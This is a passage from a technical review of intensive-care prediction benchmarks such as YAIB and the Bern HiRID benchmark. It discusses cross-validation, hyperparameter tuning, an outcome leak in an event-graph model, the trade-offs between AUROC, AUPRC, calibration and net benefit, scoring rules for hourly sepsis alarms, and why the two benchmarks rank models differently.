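A split by hospital keeps whole hospitals out of the training data. A random split of eICU puts patients from most of its 208 hospitals in both the training and test sets, so a model can score better by learning practices specific to each hospital. Holding out hospitals removes that advantage and usually gives a lower but more realistic estimate of performance at a hospital the model wasn't trained on.

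YAIB's standard protocol is five repeats of five-fold cross-validation on randomly divided stays. In each run, the code sets some of the training stays aside for validation and stops training when the validation score hasn't improved for 10 passes through the data. It then averages the 25 test scores.

This average estimates how well a model would do on new patients from the same database. The spread shows how much the score depends on which patients are in the test set and on the random starting point of training. Neither estimates performance at another hospital or in a later year. The 25 runs share most of their data, since two training sets within a repeat have about three quarters of their stays in common. They are therefore much weaker evidence that a difference is real than 25 separate experiments would be.

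For the Bern benchmark, Yèche and colleagues train each model ten times on one fixed split, so their error margins reflect only the randomness of training. Their margin of 0.0 for logistic regression just means that refitting gives the same model every time.

### Tuning budgets

Every model has hyperparameters, which are settings chosen before training, such as tree depth or hidden state size. YAIB searches for good values with Bayesian optimisation. It tries a few random combinations, fits a statistical model of how the settings affect the score, and uses this model to pick the next combination.

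| | Neural networks | Classical models |
|---|---|---|
| Combinations tried | 30 | 50 |
| of which random at the start | 5 | 10 |
| Folds used to score each one | 2 | 3 |
| Training runs in the search | 60 | 150 |
| Time for an hourly classification task | about 60 minutes | about 10 minutes |

The difference is mainly due to how much computation the models need, and it isn't obvious how much tuning each should get for a fair comparison. The same number of trials would search a transformer's settings less thoroughly than those of logistic regression, which has three. Equal computing time would give the classical models several times as many trials as the networks. YAIB's choice is defensible and at least gives every model a proper search.

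In many papers, the models being compared don't get equal tuning. A team may adjust its own model for weeks, then run the older ones once with default settings. On MIMIC-IV mortality, YAIB's LightGBM and its four networks all score within one AUROC point of each other, and a poor learning rate (the size of each training step) can easily lower a network's score by more than that. A new model can then score higher because it was tuned more.

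YAIB's own hyperparameter search also covered a limited range. In 15 of its 20 problems, the search for LightGBM ended at a tree depth of 7, the largest value allowed. In 18 of 80 cases, the search for the networks ended at the highest learning rate allowed. Better settings may lie outside these limits, so both kinds of model could probably score a little higher.

A fixed LightGBM setting may have mattered more. The published configuration requires at least 1,000 training examples in each final group of a tree. This is not a problem with millions of hourly rows, but the kidney function task has only about 8,000 stays in Amsterdam and 7,500 in HiRID. With a fifth of them set aside for testing, a tree can form at most six groups. LightGBM had a higher error than the elastic net only in these two databases (a mean of 0.32 mg/dL against 0.24 in Amsterdam) and a lower error in the two larger ones.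 The setting is a plausible but untested explanation, and anyone who uses LightGBM as a baseline for this task should lower it.

The hyperparameter search also isn't fully separate from the test. YAIB tunes on the first two or three folds and uses the chosen settings in all 25 runs, so patients whose data helped determine the settings can be test patients in a later run. Nested cross-validation is stricter because it repeats the whole search inside each training set. This would multiply the computation needed for tuning, and the bias is probably small with only a few settings.

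### A leak in an event-graph model

Inputs can leak the outcome even if the cohort rule doesn't, usually through entries added to the record after the moment of prediction. *Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations* (2026), a study of what networks learn from hospital records, gives comfort care orders and the withdrawal of treatment near the end of a stay as examples. Its main ICU results therefore use only the first 48 hours.

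A case from 2026 shows how such a leak can go uncorrected in a published preprint. Uddin and colleagues built a neural network that represents each ICU stay as a graph, with a central node for the stay, other nodes for variables such as heart rate, and a link for each measurement with its time and value. The model used the first 48 hours to predict death in hospital. In the preprint, it reached an AUROC of 0.845 on MIMIC-IV, against 0.769 for logistic regression, 0.773 for a transformer and 0.843 for a recurrent network designed for missing data. The baselines did not include gradient boosting.

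Their follow-up paper, *Variable-aware representation, not relation typing, explains the performance of an event-graph model*, reports that the central node in their original model contained the total length of the ICU stay, which isn't known until the patient leaves. Among the patients, all of whom had stayed at least 48 hours, longer stays went with a higher risk of death. The model's input at hour 48 therefore revealed whether the patient would leave the next day or three weeks later.

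In the corrected model, the central node holds only age and sex. Uddin and colleagues also stopped training the model to predict length of stay as a side task, and they changed the split and the preparation of the inputs. The difference between the old and new scores therefore doesn't show how much the leak added. The leaky score of 0.845 was believable for this task, so the leak was easier to overlook than one that produces an AUROC of 0.99. A leak that adds only a point or two can decide a ranking without anyone noticing.

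Uddin and colleagues describe the baselines as considerably weaker than properly built models on tabular data. None of the models in the preprint were tuned systematically, and the transformer's score varied widely between random starts, with a standard deviation of 0.066. Uddin and colleagues had at first trained logistic regression on the wrong file, with 51,838 stays instead of 31,142, but fixed this before publishing the preprint.

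For the new comparison, the models were developed on patients from 2008 to 2016 and tested on patients from 2017 to 2019, patients from 2020 to 2022, and 54,696 eICU stays. The gradient-boosted trees received age, sex and six summaries per variable (last value, mean, standard deviation, minimum, maximum and count). Their AUROC was about 0.91 on the 2017–2019 patients and 0.90 on the 2020–2022 patients. Tuning changed these scores by no more than 0.002, so most of the baseline's performance came from the features.

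The corrected graph model scored 0.007 to 0.011 lower than gradient boosting on MIMIC-IV. On eICU, the average of five graph models scored 0.825, against 0.788 for APACHE IVa, an established severity score. That comparison favours the graph models because they used 48 hours of data and APACHE uses 24, although APACHE also uses diagnoses. Uddin and colleagues state that their model does not outperform gradient boosting.

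The largest improvement came from preparing the inputs differently. The old version scaled all vital signs together and all laboratory tests together, and didn't label nodes with the variable they stood for, so the model could distinguish heart rate from oxygen saturation only by the size of the numbers. Scaling each variable separately and labelling the nodes raised the AUROC from 0.846 to 0.896 on the 2020–2022 patients and from 0.699 to 0.809 on eICU. The effects of the two changes can't be separated. After both changes, processing each type of link separately, which the preprint series had presented as useful, made a difference of less than 0.005.

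Researchers can also measure the effect of a suspected leak before deciding what to do about it. *TWICE*, a model that forecasts the course of ICU patients, takes the existence of a clinical note as an input but not its text. About 10% of the notes carried a time earlier than their creation. Moving every note to the time staff first filed it and refitting a simple baseline changed the baseline's mean AUROC from 0.8444 to 0.8434, about the difference between two fits of the same model, so the paper kept the original times. It also disclosed that some early diagnostic runs had used data from test patients, and that none of the reported numbers came from those runs.

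### What to publish

Leaks and weak baselines like these are hard to find from a paper's text, so outsiders need the files. Van de Water and colleagues ask teams to share their concept dictionary, cohort code, preprocessing, model settings and software versions, as well as the configuration of any experiment-tracking software and the data-loading code if they adjusted it. They prefer a public code repository, with new cohort code ideally built from a copy of YAIB's so that readers can see each change.

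The file with the model's settings and search ranges matters even when a paper prints them. YAIB's paper gives a search range of 32 to 128 for the GRU's hidden size but reports chosen values as high as 256, which a search over the printed range would miss.

These requests don't cover which stays were in which fold. YAIB's run command accepts a random seed, which should reproduce the split if the cohort and software versions are the same, but ricu's bug fixes can change the cohort by a few stays, so the same seed may give a different split. A file listing the stay identifiers in each fold is safer, and Uddin and colleagues planned to release one for their preprint along with the trained models.

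## Choosing the metric and the way predictions are scored

A trained model assigns a predicted risk to each test patient, or to each hour of each stay. To turn these risks into one score, researchers must choose a metric and decide which predictions to count. They nearly always report the metric, but many give little detail about which predictions they counted. On one German dataset, changing only the set of predictions scored moved the AUROC of the same sepsis model from 0.61 to about 0.75.

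### What each metric measures

Most metrics for yes-or-no outcomes start from a threshold. The model flags every patient whose risk is at or above it, which gives three basic quantities:

- The true-positive rate (TPR), also called recall or sensitivity, is the share of patients with the outcome whom the model flags.
- The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of patients without the outcome whom the model flags.
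- Precision is the share of flagged patients who have the outcome.

Lowering the threshold raises the TPR and the FPR together, so one pair of values describes only one way of using the model. AUROC avoids the choice of threshold by taking the area under the curve of TPR against FPR over all thresholds. This area equals a simple probability:

AUROC = P(*s*₊ > *s*₋)

Here *s*₊ is the score of a randomly chosen patient with the outcome and *s*₋ the score of a randomly chosen patient without it. AUROC therefore measures how often the model ranks such a pair correctly. Random guessing gives 0.5 however rare the outcome is, which *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets* presents as one of the metric's main advantages.

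AUPRC is the area under the curve of precision against recall. Researchers usually approximate it by average precision. They go down the list of patients from the highest predicted risk to the lowest, note the precision each time they reach a patient with the outcome, and average these values. AUPRC reflects how many of the patients near the top of the list have the outcome. Random guessing gives an AUPRC equal to the prevalence of the outcome.

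For predicted quantities, such as creatinine or days of stay, the usual metric is the mean absolute error:

MAE = (1/*n*) · Σ |*ŷ*ᵢ − *y*ᵢ|

Here *ŷ*ᵢ is the prediction for case *i* and *y*ᵢ is the true value. MAE is in the same units as the predicted value, so readers can compare it with familiar quantities. In YAIB's kidney function task, the best model in each database has an MAE of 0.23 to 0.28 mg/dL. The average error is therefore nearly as large as the 0.3 mg/dL rise that can count as acute kidney injury.

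MAE is harder to interpret for length of stay, because a patient who dies in three days and one who goes home in three days have the same target. *A comprehensive benchmark for COVID-19 predictive modeling using electronic health records* (Gao, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) has the model predict both the outcome and the remaining days. If the predicted outcome is right, the error is the usual difference in days. If it is wrong, the error is the sum of the distances from the predicted stay and the true stay to a long reference stay (the 95th percentile). With a reference of 20 days, predicting four days when the truth is three gives an error of 1 if the outcome is right and 16 + 17 = 33 if it is wrong. The paper reduces the penalty early in the stay, when nobody could be sure of the outcome. It is reasonable to penalise confusing death with recovery far more than any ordinary error in the number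 of days, but how much more is arbitrary.

Calibration concerns the risks themselves. A model is calibrated if, for every value *x*, the outcome occurs in a share *x* of the cases to which it assigns the risk *x*:

P(*Y* = 1 | *s* = *x*) = *x*

AUROC and AUPRC can't detect poor calibration because they depend only on the order of the scores. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) points out that dividing every risk by 100 would leave both unchanged. Its example of calibration is ADNEX, a model that estimates the risk that an ovarian tumour is malignant. On 894 new patients, ADNEX had an AUROC of 0.91, but there were 23% more cancers than its risk estimates implied.

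The balanced class weights that YAIB uses for its networks are one cause of poor calibration. They multiply the predicted odds of the outcome by roughly (1 − *p*)/*p*, where *p* is the prevalence. At eICU's death rate of 5.5%, the factor is 17, so the model would predict a risk of about 50% for a patient whose true risk is 5.5%, though its AUROC might still be excellent.

Van Calster and colleagues recommend a calibration plot, which shows the observed rate of the outcome for each level of predicted risk. Two numbers can accompany it. The ratio of observed to expected cases shows whether the risks are too low or too high overall, and the calibration slope shows whether they are too extreme (below 1) or too cautious (above 1). The Brier score, the average squared difference between the risk and the outcome (0 or 1), reflects both calibration and ranking.

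Benchmark papers rarely report any of these. YAIB's software can record a calibration curve, but its main results contain only AUROC, AUPRC and MAE. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to survey 2,610 papers from three machine learning conferences. AUROC was the most common metric at the health conference, and fewer than 15% of papers used the Brier score.

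### How prevalence changes AUPRC

Precision depends on the prevalence *p* as well as on the model:

precision = TPR · *p* / (TPR · *p* + FPR · (1 − *p*))

Precision is the share of all patients whom the model flags correctly, divided by the total share it flags, correctly or wrongly. Suppose a model always has a true positive rate (TPR) of 0.8 and a false positive rate (FPR) of 0.2. In YAIB's Amsterdam mortality cohort, where 15.8% of patients die, its precision is 0.126 / (0.126 + 0.168), or 43%. In the eICU cohort, where 5.5% die, it is 0.044 / (0.044 + 0.189), or 19%. The model separates deaths from survivors equally well in both cohorts, but eICU has more survivors for every death, so the model raises more false alarms for each correct one. In hourly sepsis prediction, where about 1% of hours are positive, the same TPR and FPR give a precision of 4%, or about 25 false alarms for each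 correct one.

AUPRC averages precision over all levels of recall, so it inherits this dependence. The table shows YAIB's mortality results for LightGBM.

| | AmsterdamUMCdb | eICU |
|---|---|---|
| Death rate | 15.8% | 5.5% |
| AUROC | 84.5 | 85.7 |
| AUPRC | 53.7 | 36.0 |
| AUPRC divided by the death rate | 3.4 | 6.5 |
| Share of the distance from guessing to a perfect score | 45% | 32% |

LightGBM has a much higher AUPRC in Amsterdam than in eICU, but its AUROC is slightly higher in eICU. The difference in death rates is enough to explain the AUPRC gap, so the gap doesn't show that the model works better in Amsterdam. If the scores of patients who die and of patients who survive followed two bell curves of equal width, far enough apart to give an AUROC of 85, the AUPRC would be about 57 at Amsterdam's death rate and about 34 at eICU's. The real AUPRCs are somewhat closer together.

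Dividing AUPRC by the prevalence allows higher scores in databases where the outcome is rarer. A perfect model has an AUPRC of 100, so the highest possible ratio is 6.3 in Amsterdam and 18.2 in eICU. The last row of the table uses another reasonable correction, the model's improvement over guessing as a share of the largest possible improvement. The model does better in eICU by the ratio and better in Amsterdam by the last row, and neither number shows which database is easier to predict.

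A sounder approach is to give the test sets the same prevalence, for example by randomly removing patients without the outcome from the database where they are more common. AUPRC values from papers that don't state the prevalence can't be compared. When models are tested on the same patients and labels within one database, the prevalence is the same for all of them and doesn't distort the comparison.

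AUROC does not depend on prevalence, provided the mix of patients within each outcome group stays the same. In practice, a different prevalence often comes with a different mix of patients, which can also change the AUROC, as happened when YAIB applied its minimum-stay rule to the Bern data.

### Whether rare outcomes call for AUPRC

Many researchers prefer AUPRC when the outcome is rare, on the grounds that AUROC looks too optimistic. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, argue that this preference is a mistake. They start by writing both metrics in the same form:

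AUROC = 1 − E[FPR(*t*)]

AUPRC = 1 − (1 − *p*) · E[FPR(*t*) / P(*s* > *t*)]

The average E runs over the scores *t* of the patients who have the outcome. Each score is used in turn as the threshold, and FPR(*t*) is the false-positive rate at that threshold. Apart from the constant 1 − *p*, the formulas differ only in that AUPRC divides by P(*s* > *t*), the share of all patients who score above the threshold. This share is small at high thresholds, so AUPRC gives much more weight to false positives with high scores, while AUROC weights all false positives equally.

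If ten patients are ranked by predicted risk and the two who die are in second and sixth place, the AUROC is 0.69 and the average precision is 0.42. If a better model swaps the first two patients, the AUROC rises to 0.75 and the average precision to 0.67. If it swaps the fifth and sixth patients instead, the AUROC also rises to 0.75, but the average precision rises only to 0.45. McDermott and colleagues prove that, in general, correcting the order of two neighbouring patients adds the same amount to AUROC anywhere in the list, but adds more to AUPRC the higher up the list they are.

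The choice between AUROC and AUPRC depends on which mistakes matter, and knowing that an outcome is rare isn't enough to decide that. McDermott and colleagues recommend AUROC for comparing models without a particular use in mind, and for screening, where missing a case is harmful and the missed cases are those the model ranks low. They recommend AUPRC where false positives are expensive and only the top-ranked candidates matter, such as when choosing molecules for laboratory tests. They don't object to reporting both.

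AUPRC can also favour some patients over others. If the outcome is much more common in one group, that group will fill the top of the ranking, and the corrections that raise AUPRC most will be among its patients. In a simulation with two groups whose outcome rates were 5% and 1%, researchers repeatedly chose the best of 15 random reshufflings of the ranking. Choosing by AUROC improved the ranking in both groups, while choosing by AUPRC improved it in the common-outcome group and worsened it in the other. An intensive care benchmark that mixes emergency admissions with patients recovering from planned surgery could have the same problem.

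The evidence from real data is weaker. McDermott and colleagues trained boosted trees on four datasets, one of them from MIMIC, and compared groups by sex and race. The results were mixed where the groups had similar outcome rates, and AUPRC favoured the higher-rate group more clearly as the difference in rates grew. The theorem behind the fairness argument also assumes that the model is perfectly calibrated in the group with the rarer outcome, which is seldom true of real models.

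A search of 1.5 million papers found 424 that claimed AUPRC was better for rare outcomes. Of these, 167 cited no source for the claim, and another 135 cited only papers that do not make it.

No formal rebuttal has appeared so far, but some researchers have explained why they still use AUPRC. A post on the blog Blopig accepts that AUPRC can be a biased target for choosing or tuning a model, but defends using it to evaluate a finished one. *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer* reports both metrics because a model can have a high AUROC and still have few real cases among its top-ranked patients. *Benchmarking Open-Source Pathology Foundation Models for Breast Cancer Biomarker Prediction* gives the example of HER2, a tumour marker present in about 21% of the slides. The AUROC of 0.71 to 0.74 looked passable, but the AUPRC was only 0.41 to 0.45, and at the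 default threshold the models found 7% to 8% of the positive slides.

The HER2 example shows that AUROC alone is not enough, but readers can't get the example's most alarming figure, the sensitivity at a threshold, from AUPRC either. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026), on detecting early oesophageal cancer, argues that both metrics fall short because neither shows how many false positives staff would have to deal with.

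Van Calster and colleagues also argue against AUPRC, for a different reason. Precision and recall ignore true negatives, the patients correctly predicted not to have the outcome, and in medicine these patients usually matter. AUPRC therefore mixes how well a model ranks patients with how useful it is, without specifying how much weight each kind of error should get, which determines usefulness. They recommend AUROC for ranking and a separate measure of clinical usefulness. They have since published this guidance in a journal as *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (2025).

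Flores and colleagues are less satisfied with AUROC. They show that AUROC and AUPRC suit situations where staff can act on only a limited number of patients, such as when filling a few free beds, and don't know that number in advance. If doctors can decide on each patient's treatment independently, the Brier score fits better. They also cite an older result that, for a calibrated model, AUROC averages the loss from wrong decisions over thresholds taken from the model's own scores. Two models can therefore be judged under different assumptions about how bad a missed case is.

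In YAIB, the choice of metric changes which model wins. The table compares logistic regression with LightGBM on the hourly sepsis task.

| Database | AUROC, logistic regression | AUROC, LightGBM | AUPRC, logistic regression | AUPRC, LightGBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AmsterdamUMCdb | 74.7 | 74.0 | 4.0 | 5.2 |
| HiRID | 76.5 | 76.1 | 8.4 | 10.4 |
| eICU | 71.8 | 69.1 | 2.9 | 3.3 |
| MIMIC-IV | 77.1 | 77.5 | 4.6 | 5.9 |

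Logistic regression has the higher AUROC in three of the four databases, though two of those leads are small enough to be noise, and LightGBM has the higher AUPRC in all four. By McDermott and colleagues' argument, LightGBM is probably better at picking out the hours with the highest risk and worse at ordering the rest. For a sepsis alarm that staff can tolerate only a few times a day, LightGBM may be the better choice despite its lower AUROC. There is less reason to prefer it in a general benchmark that isn't designed for a particular hospital. Researchers should report both metrics and name the main one before looking at the results, since otherwise they can choose whichever favours their model.

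### Which predictions to count

For a task with one prediction per stay, it is clear which predictions to pool when computing the metric. YAIB scores each mortality prediction at hour 24, which assumes that staff consult the model once, at that hour. The Pediatric Sepsis Data Challenge also scored one prediction per stay, made at admission, using the true positive rate at a fixed maximum false positive rate.

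A model that updates its risk every hour produces dozens of predictions per patient, and researchers have pooled them in several ways. Do, Rockenschaub and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Evaluation Strategy on Sepsis Prediction Model Performance Metrics*, compared three of them:

- **Fixed horizon.** Each patient contributes one prediction, made a set number of hours before the onset of sepsis.
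- **Peak score.** Each patient contributes the highest risk that the model gave at any time before onset.
- **Continuous.** Every hour before onset counts. With a six-hour horizon, the last six hours before onset are positive, and all earlier hours are negative, as are all hours of patients without sepsis.

Patients without sepsis, the controls, have no onset time, so the researcher has to choose where their records end. One option is to use the whole stay, up to seven days. The other is onset matching, which pairs each control at random with a septic patient whose onset came no later than the end of the control's stay. If the septic patient's onset was at hour 30, the control's record also ends at hour 30.

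### One sepsis model under several scoring rules

Do and colleagues used a TCN trained on 67,056 MIMIC-IV stays, the same number as in YAIB's sepsis cohort. Every hour it predicted the risk of sepsis in the next six hours. They tested it on held-out MIMIC-IV patients and, without retraining, on 40,132 stays from eight ICUs of the Charité hospital in Berlin, where 10.3% of stays had sepsis. The rows of the table differ only in the scoring rule.

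| Scoring rule | AUROC in Berlin without matching | Effect of matching in Berlin | Effect of matching in MIMIC-IV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed horizon, 6 hours | 0.61 | Minimal | −0.14 |
| Peak score | Similar to continuous | +0.08 | +0.04 |
| Continuous, 6 hours | 0.67 | Minimal | −0.06 |

The continuous AUROC in MIMIC-IV was 0.84 without matching and about 0.78 with matching. The fixed-horizon rule gave a slightly higher score than the continuous rule in MIMIC-IV and a clearly lower score in Berlin. A paper that says only that its model "predicts sepsis six hours ahead" could be reporting any of these scores.

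The loss of 0.14 comes mostly from the change in where the controls' records end. Without matching, the fixed-horizon rule scores a control six hours before the end of the record, when the patient is often well enough to leave and easy to tell apart from one about to develop sepsis. Matching moves the comparison to an earlier point in the stay, when the control may still be quite ill. Do and colleagues plotted the average predicted risk over time and found that it dropped markedly as unmatched controls approached discharge.

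Peak scoring has the opposite problem, because a longer record has more chances to produce a high score. Suppose a patient without sepsis has a 1% chance of a false alarm in each hour, independently of the other hours. The chance of at least one false alarm is then 21% over a day and 82% over a week. The real effect is smaller because predictions from neighbouring hours are similar. If controls have longer records than septic patients, their peak scores rise and the AUROC falls. Matching removes this disadvantage, which is why it raised the peak-score AUROC in both hospitals.

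Even the direction of that effect depended on which patients were included. When Do and colleagues varied the prediction horizon, they took the peak score only within the horizon and dropped patients whose stays were too short for it. In that analysis, matching lowered the peak-score AUROC in MIMIC-IV.

The scoring rule also affected which model did better. At the standard settings, the TCN beat logistic regression in every comparison except under the unmatched fixed-horizon rule in Berlin, where logistic regression did better. The team repeated the main analysis with a GRU and a transformer and found the same pattern of effects, so the results are not specific to the TCN.

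The horizon also affects the score. In MIMIC-IV, shortening it from six hours to one raised the continuous AUROC from 0.84 to 0.87, and the fixed-horizon AUROC reached 0.92. The scores rose even though an hour's warning is less useful than six. The researchers also extended the horizon to 100 hours as a check, since no model should be able to predict sepsis four days ahead. In Berlin the AUROC fell towards chance, as expected, but in MIMIC-IV it stayed elevated, which suggests that the model had partly learned to recognise generally ill patients or hospital practices rather than sepsis.

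Do and colleagues prefer continuous scoring without matching, because staff would see a new risk estimate every hour from admission to discharge. Fixed-horizon scoring depends on the time of onset, which no hospital knows in advance. This is a good argument for using continuous scoring to estimate how a model would perform in use, but it is less convincing for comparing models, since part of the unmatched score comes from recognising patients who are about to go home, which doctors rarely need help with. Papers could also report the matched score, which requires no retraining.

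Continuous scoring also requires deciding how to weight the hours, because long stays contribute more of them. Do and colleagues weighted the hours so that each patient counts about equally. Without such weights, a model could score well mainly by predicting accurately for patients with long stays.

The Berlin data had no cultures, so the study identified suspected infections from antibiotics alone, and the Berlin AUROCs may be low partly because these labels are noisy. After adjusting the risks on Berlin data, the team reports Brier scores of 0.04 to 0.09, depending on the scoring rule, and calls the model reasonably calibrated. That conclusion deserves caution because giving every patient the average risk of 10.3% would already score 0.103 × 0.897 = 0.092. A Brier score is hard to interpret without this baseline, which is lower under continuous scoring because fewer of the predictions are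 positive.

### Recall by event and the number of alarms

Hourly recall can understate how useful a warning system is. If a model raises an alarm in only one of the six hours before sepsis, its recall over those hours is 17%, but it still warned the staff. Event-level recall is the share of sepsis cases with at least one alarm in a chosen window before onset. It reflects usefulness only if one alarm is enough and somebody acts on it. It also doesn't account for false alarms, so a model that raises an alarm every hour reaches 100%.

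Event-level recall therefore needs to be reported with an alarm count. Do and colleagues set the model's threshold to give 80% sensitivity and counted the alarms per patient per hour.

| | MIMIC-IV, septic | MIMIC-IV, not septic | Berlin, septic | Berlin, not septic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every alarm counts | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.74 | 0.55 |
| Four hours of silence after each alarm | 0.18 | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.14 |

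In a unit with 20 patients, none of whom develops sepsis, the silenced rates amount to about 29 false alarms a day in Boston and 67 in Berlin. This burden is hard to judge from the AUROCs of 0.84 and 0.67. The count also assumes that every alarm takes staff the same effort, although the fifth alarm for a patient whom a doctor has just examined probably gets less attention than the first.

### Scores that reward early warnings

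The PhysioNet challenge of 2019 scored hourly sepsis predictions with a single utility score that, as Do and colleagues describe it, rewards early detection and penalises false alarms and alarms that come much too early or too late. An alarm earns credit from 12 hours before onset to three hours after, with a maximum of one point at six hours before. A false alarm loses 0.05 points per hour, and failing to raise an alarm for a septic patient loses up to two points per hour as onset approaches and passes. The total is rescaled so that a perfect system scores 1 and one that never raises an alarm scores 0.

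These numbers reflect a judgement that one ideally timed alarm is worth 20 hours of false ones. A unit with few nurses might want a very different ratio, which could change the ranking of the entries. The organisers also tested the entries on patients from a third hospital system that had supplied no training data. The leading entries did well on new patients from the two training systems but scored below zero on the third, which is worse than never raising an alarm. An AUROC could not have shown this, because it does not compare a model with that baseline.

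Gao and colleagues use a similar score for predicting death in COVID-19 patients. It gives full marks to early correct alarms, penalises a missed death more heavily the closer it is, and deducts 0.1 for a false alarm. They state that changing the penalties does not affect how the models compare. This may be true for the values they tried but can't be true in general, because a high enough penalty for false alarms must favour the model with the fewest. A model that never predicts death scores −1 here and 0 on the PhysioNet score, so the two scores can't be compared directly.

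### Net benefit

Net benefit derives the cost of a false alarm from the threshold at which doctors would act:

net benefit = TP/*n* − (FP/*n*) · *t*/(1 − *t*)

TP and FP are the numbers of true and false positives among *n* patients, and *t* is the threshold. Acting at a risk of 10% means accepting up to nine unnecessary interventions for each necessary one, so each false positive counts one ninth as much as a true positive. Van Calster and colleagues compare the result with treating everyone and treating no one (which always scores 0), and a model is worth considering only if it beats both.

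Suppose the earlier model, with a TPR of 0.8 and an FPR of 0.2, has these rates at whichever threshold the doctors choose. In eICU, with a death rate of 5.5% and a threshold of 10%, its net benefit is 0.044 − 0.189/9 = 0.023. Treating everyone scores −0.05 and treating no one scores 0, so the model is useful. If the intervention is riskier and doctors act only at 20%, each false positive counts a quarter as much as a true positive, and the net benefit is 0.044 − 0.189/4 = −0.003. Using the model is then slightly worse than treating no one, though at Amsterdam's death rate its net benefit would still be clearly positive. Net benefit is above zero exactly when precision exceeds the threshold, and the model's precision in eICU is 19%.

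Net benefit assumes that decisions about patients are independent and that doctors can name a sensible risk threshold. If they can only give a range, researchers can plot net benefit across it, which is called decision curve analysis. Flores and colleagues propose a version of the Brier score that averages over only the plausible thresholds, such as 5% to 20%, instead of all thresholds from 0 to 1. Poor calibration lowers net benefit, because a model that overestimates every patient's risk will flag too many patients at any given threshold.

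Net benefit suits a single decision better than hourly alarms. In their main analysis, Do and colleagues treated each hour as a separate decision. This counts a patient with six correct alarms as six successes, although staff need to start antibiotics only once. Do and colleagues found a modest net benefit at low thresholds in MIMIC-IV and a limited one in Berlin.

### Stability of the risk over time

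Two models with the same AUROC can behave very differently at the bedside if one has a risk curve that rises steadily and the other jumps up and down. Keoliya, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Prediction of Adverse Events in Medical Time-Series Data*, introduce a benchmark called CAREBench that measures this. It has six tasks, including sepsis in emergency patients and death in hospital. For accuracy, it scores one prediction per patient, at a random time chosen so that patients with and without the event have been in hospital for similar periods. For stability, it takes all pairs of predictions up to 10 minutes apart around that time and averages their rate of change:

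*L* = average of |*f*(*t*) − *f*(*t*′)| / |*t* − *t*′|

Here *f*(*t*) is the risk at time *t*, and lower values of the metric mean a steadier curve. CAREBench also counts flips, which are crossings of the 0.5 alarm threshold in either direction.

A small transformer (GPT-2) had the best AUROC, 0.81, for predicting dangerously high potassium within the next hour, and its instability was 0.02. Qwen3-32B, a large language model that estimated the risk in words without any training on the task, had an AUROC of 0.72 and an instability of 10.7. If time is measured in hours, an instability of 10.7 corresponds to a change of about 18 percentage points between predictions a minute apart. Doctors could not use predictions that change this much, and AUROC does not measure this instability.

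The measure assumes that a patient's true risk can't change much within 10 minutes, a limit that Keoliya and colleagues chose with clinicians. This is usually right for sepsis but wrong for a sudden bleed or a cardiac arrest, where a good model should react at once. The formula doesn't account for new evidence arriving between two predictions, so it penalises a justified jump as much as a random one. It also gives a perfect score to a model whose predictions for a patient never change. A variant of GPT-2 that first forecast the patient's next measurements had an instability of 0.0000 and an AUROC of 0.78 on the potassium task, but these numbers don't show whether its risk curve was appropriately smooth or nearly flat. Comparing each patient's predicted risk at admission with that just before the event would help distinguish the two.

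## Deciding whether one model is better than another

The GRU, a recurrent network, most often scores best in YAIB, while LightGBM nearly always does in the Bern benchmark. The two benchmarks share a database, and YAIB adapted its network code from the Bern one, so the disagreement needs an explanation before either benchmark's results can guide a choice of model.

### What the two benchmarks found

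The table shows the GRU's AUROC minus LightGBM's, on a 100-point scale, for YAIB's three yes-or-no tasks. A negative value means LightGBM did better.

| Task | AmsterdamUMCdb | HiRID | eICU | MIMIC-IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICU mortality | −0.6 | +0.4 | +0.3 | −0.1 |
| Acute kidney injury, hourly | +4.8 | +2.0 | +6.3 | +6.9 |
| Sepsis, hourly | +5.7 | +4.5 | +8.3 | +6.1 |

On mortality, LightGBM and all four networks score within about one point of each other in every database, and even logistic regression is at most 1.6 points behind the best model. On the hourly tasks, the GRU is clearly ahead. For kidney injury in eICU, its AUROC is 90.9 against LightGBM's 84.6, and its AUPRC is 72.2 against 50.8.

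YAIB's other two tasks are regression tasks, and the GRU does not have the lowest error on either of them in any database. The transformer has the lowest error for remaining length of stay in all four databases, though its lead over LightGBM ranges from 2.9 hours in Amsterdam to 0.1 hours in HiRID. For creatinine on the second day, the elastic net, the TCN, the LSTM and LightGBM each have the lowest error in one database.

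Yèche and colleagues got a much more uniform result on the Bern data. Higher is better in every row except the last.

| Task and metric | LightGBM, current values only | LightGBM with summary features | Best network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death in the ICU, AUPRC | 54.6 | 62.6 | 61.0 (transformer) |
| Diagnosis group, balanced accuracy | 40.4 | 45.8 | 42.7 (transformer) |
| Circulatory failure, AUPRC | 38.9 | 38.8 | 36.8 (GRU) |
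| Respiratory failure, AUPRC | 58.5 | 60.4 | 59.4 (transformer) |
| Urine output, error in ml/kg/h | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.48 (transformer) |

LightGBM also did better on remaining length of stay, with an error of about 57 hours against roughly 60 for the networks. The one exception is the AUROC for death, where the transformer scored 90.8 and LightGBM with summary features scored 90.5.

### Where the disagreement comes from

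The model rankings for predicting death in the ICU on HiRID are nearly the same in YAIB and the Bern benchmark. In YAIB, LightGBM has the best AUPRC (40.6, against 39.4 for the best network) and the transformer has the best AUROC (84.9 against 84.4). In the Bern benchmark, the same model leads on each metric, by similarly small margins. The absolute scores differ a lot between the benchmarks because the cohorts and variables differ.

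Results for rolling predictions conflict between the two benchmarks. The GRU wins on kidney injury and sepsis in YAIB, while LightGBM wins on circulatory and respiratory failure in the Bern benchmark. The benchmarks share no rolling yes-or-no task, so any explanation for the difference has to rely on indirect evidence.

When Yèche and colleagues thinned the Bern inputs to hourly steps, the TCN and the transformer scored almost the same as they had on the finer time grid. The finer grid alone was therefore probably not lowering those two networks' scores, though the test doesn't show how LightGBM would do on an hourly grid.

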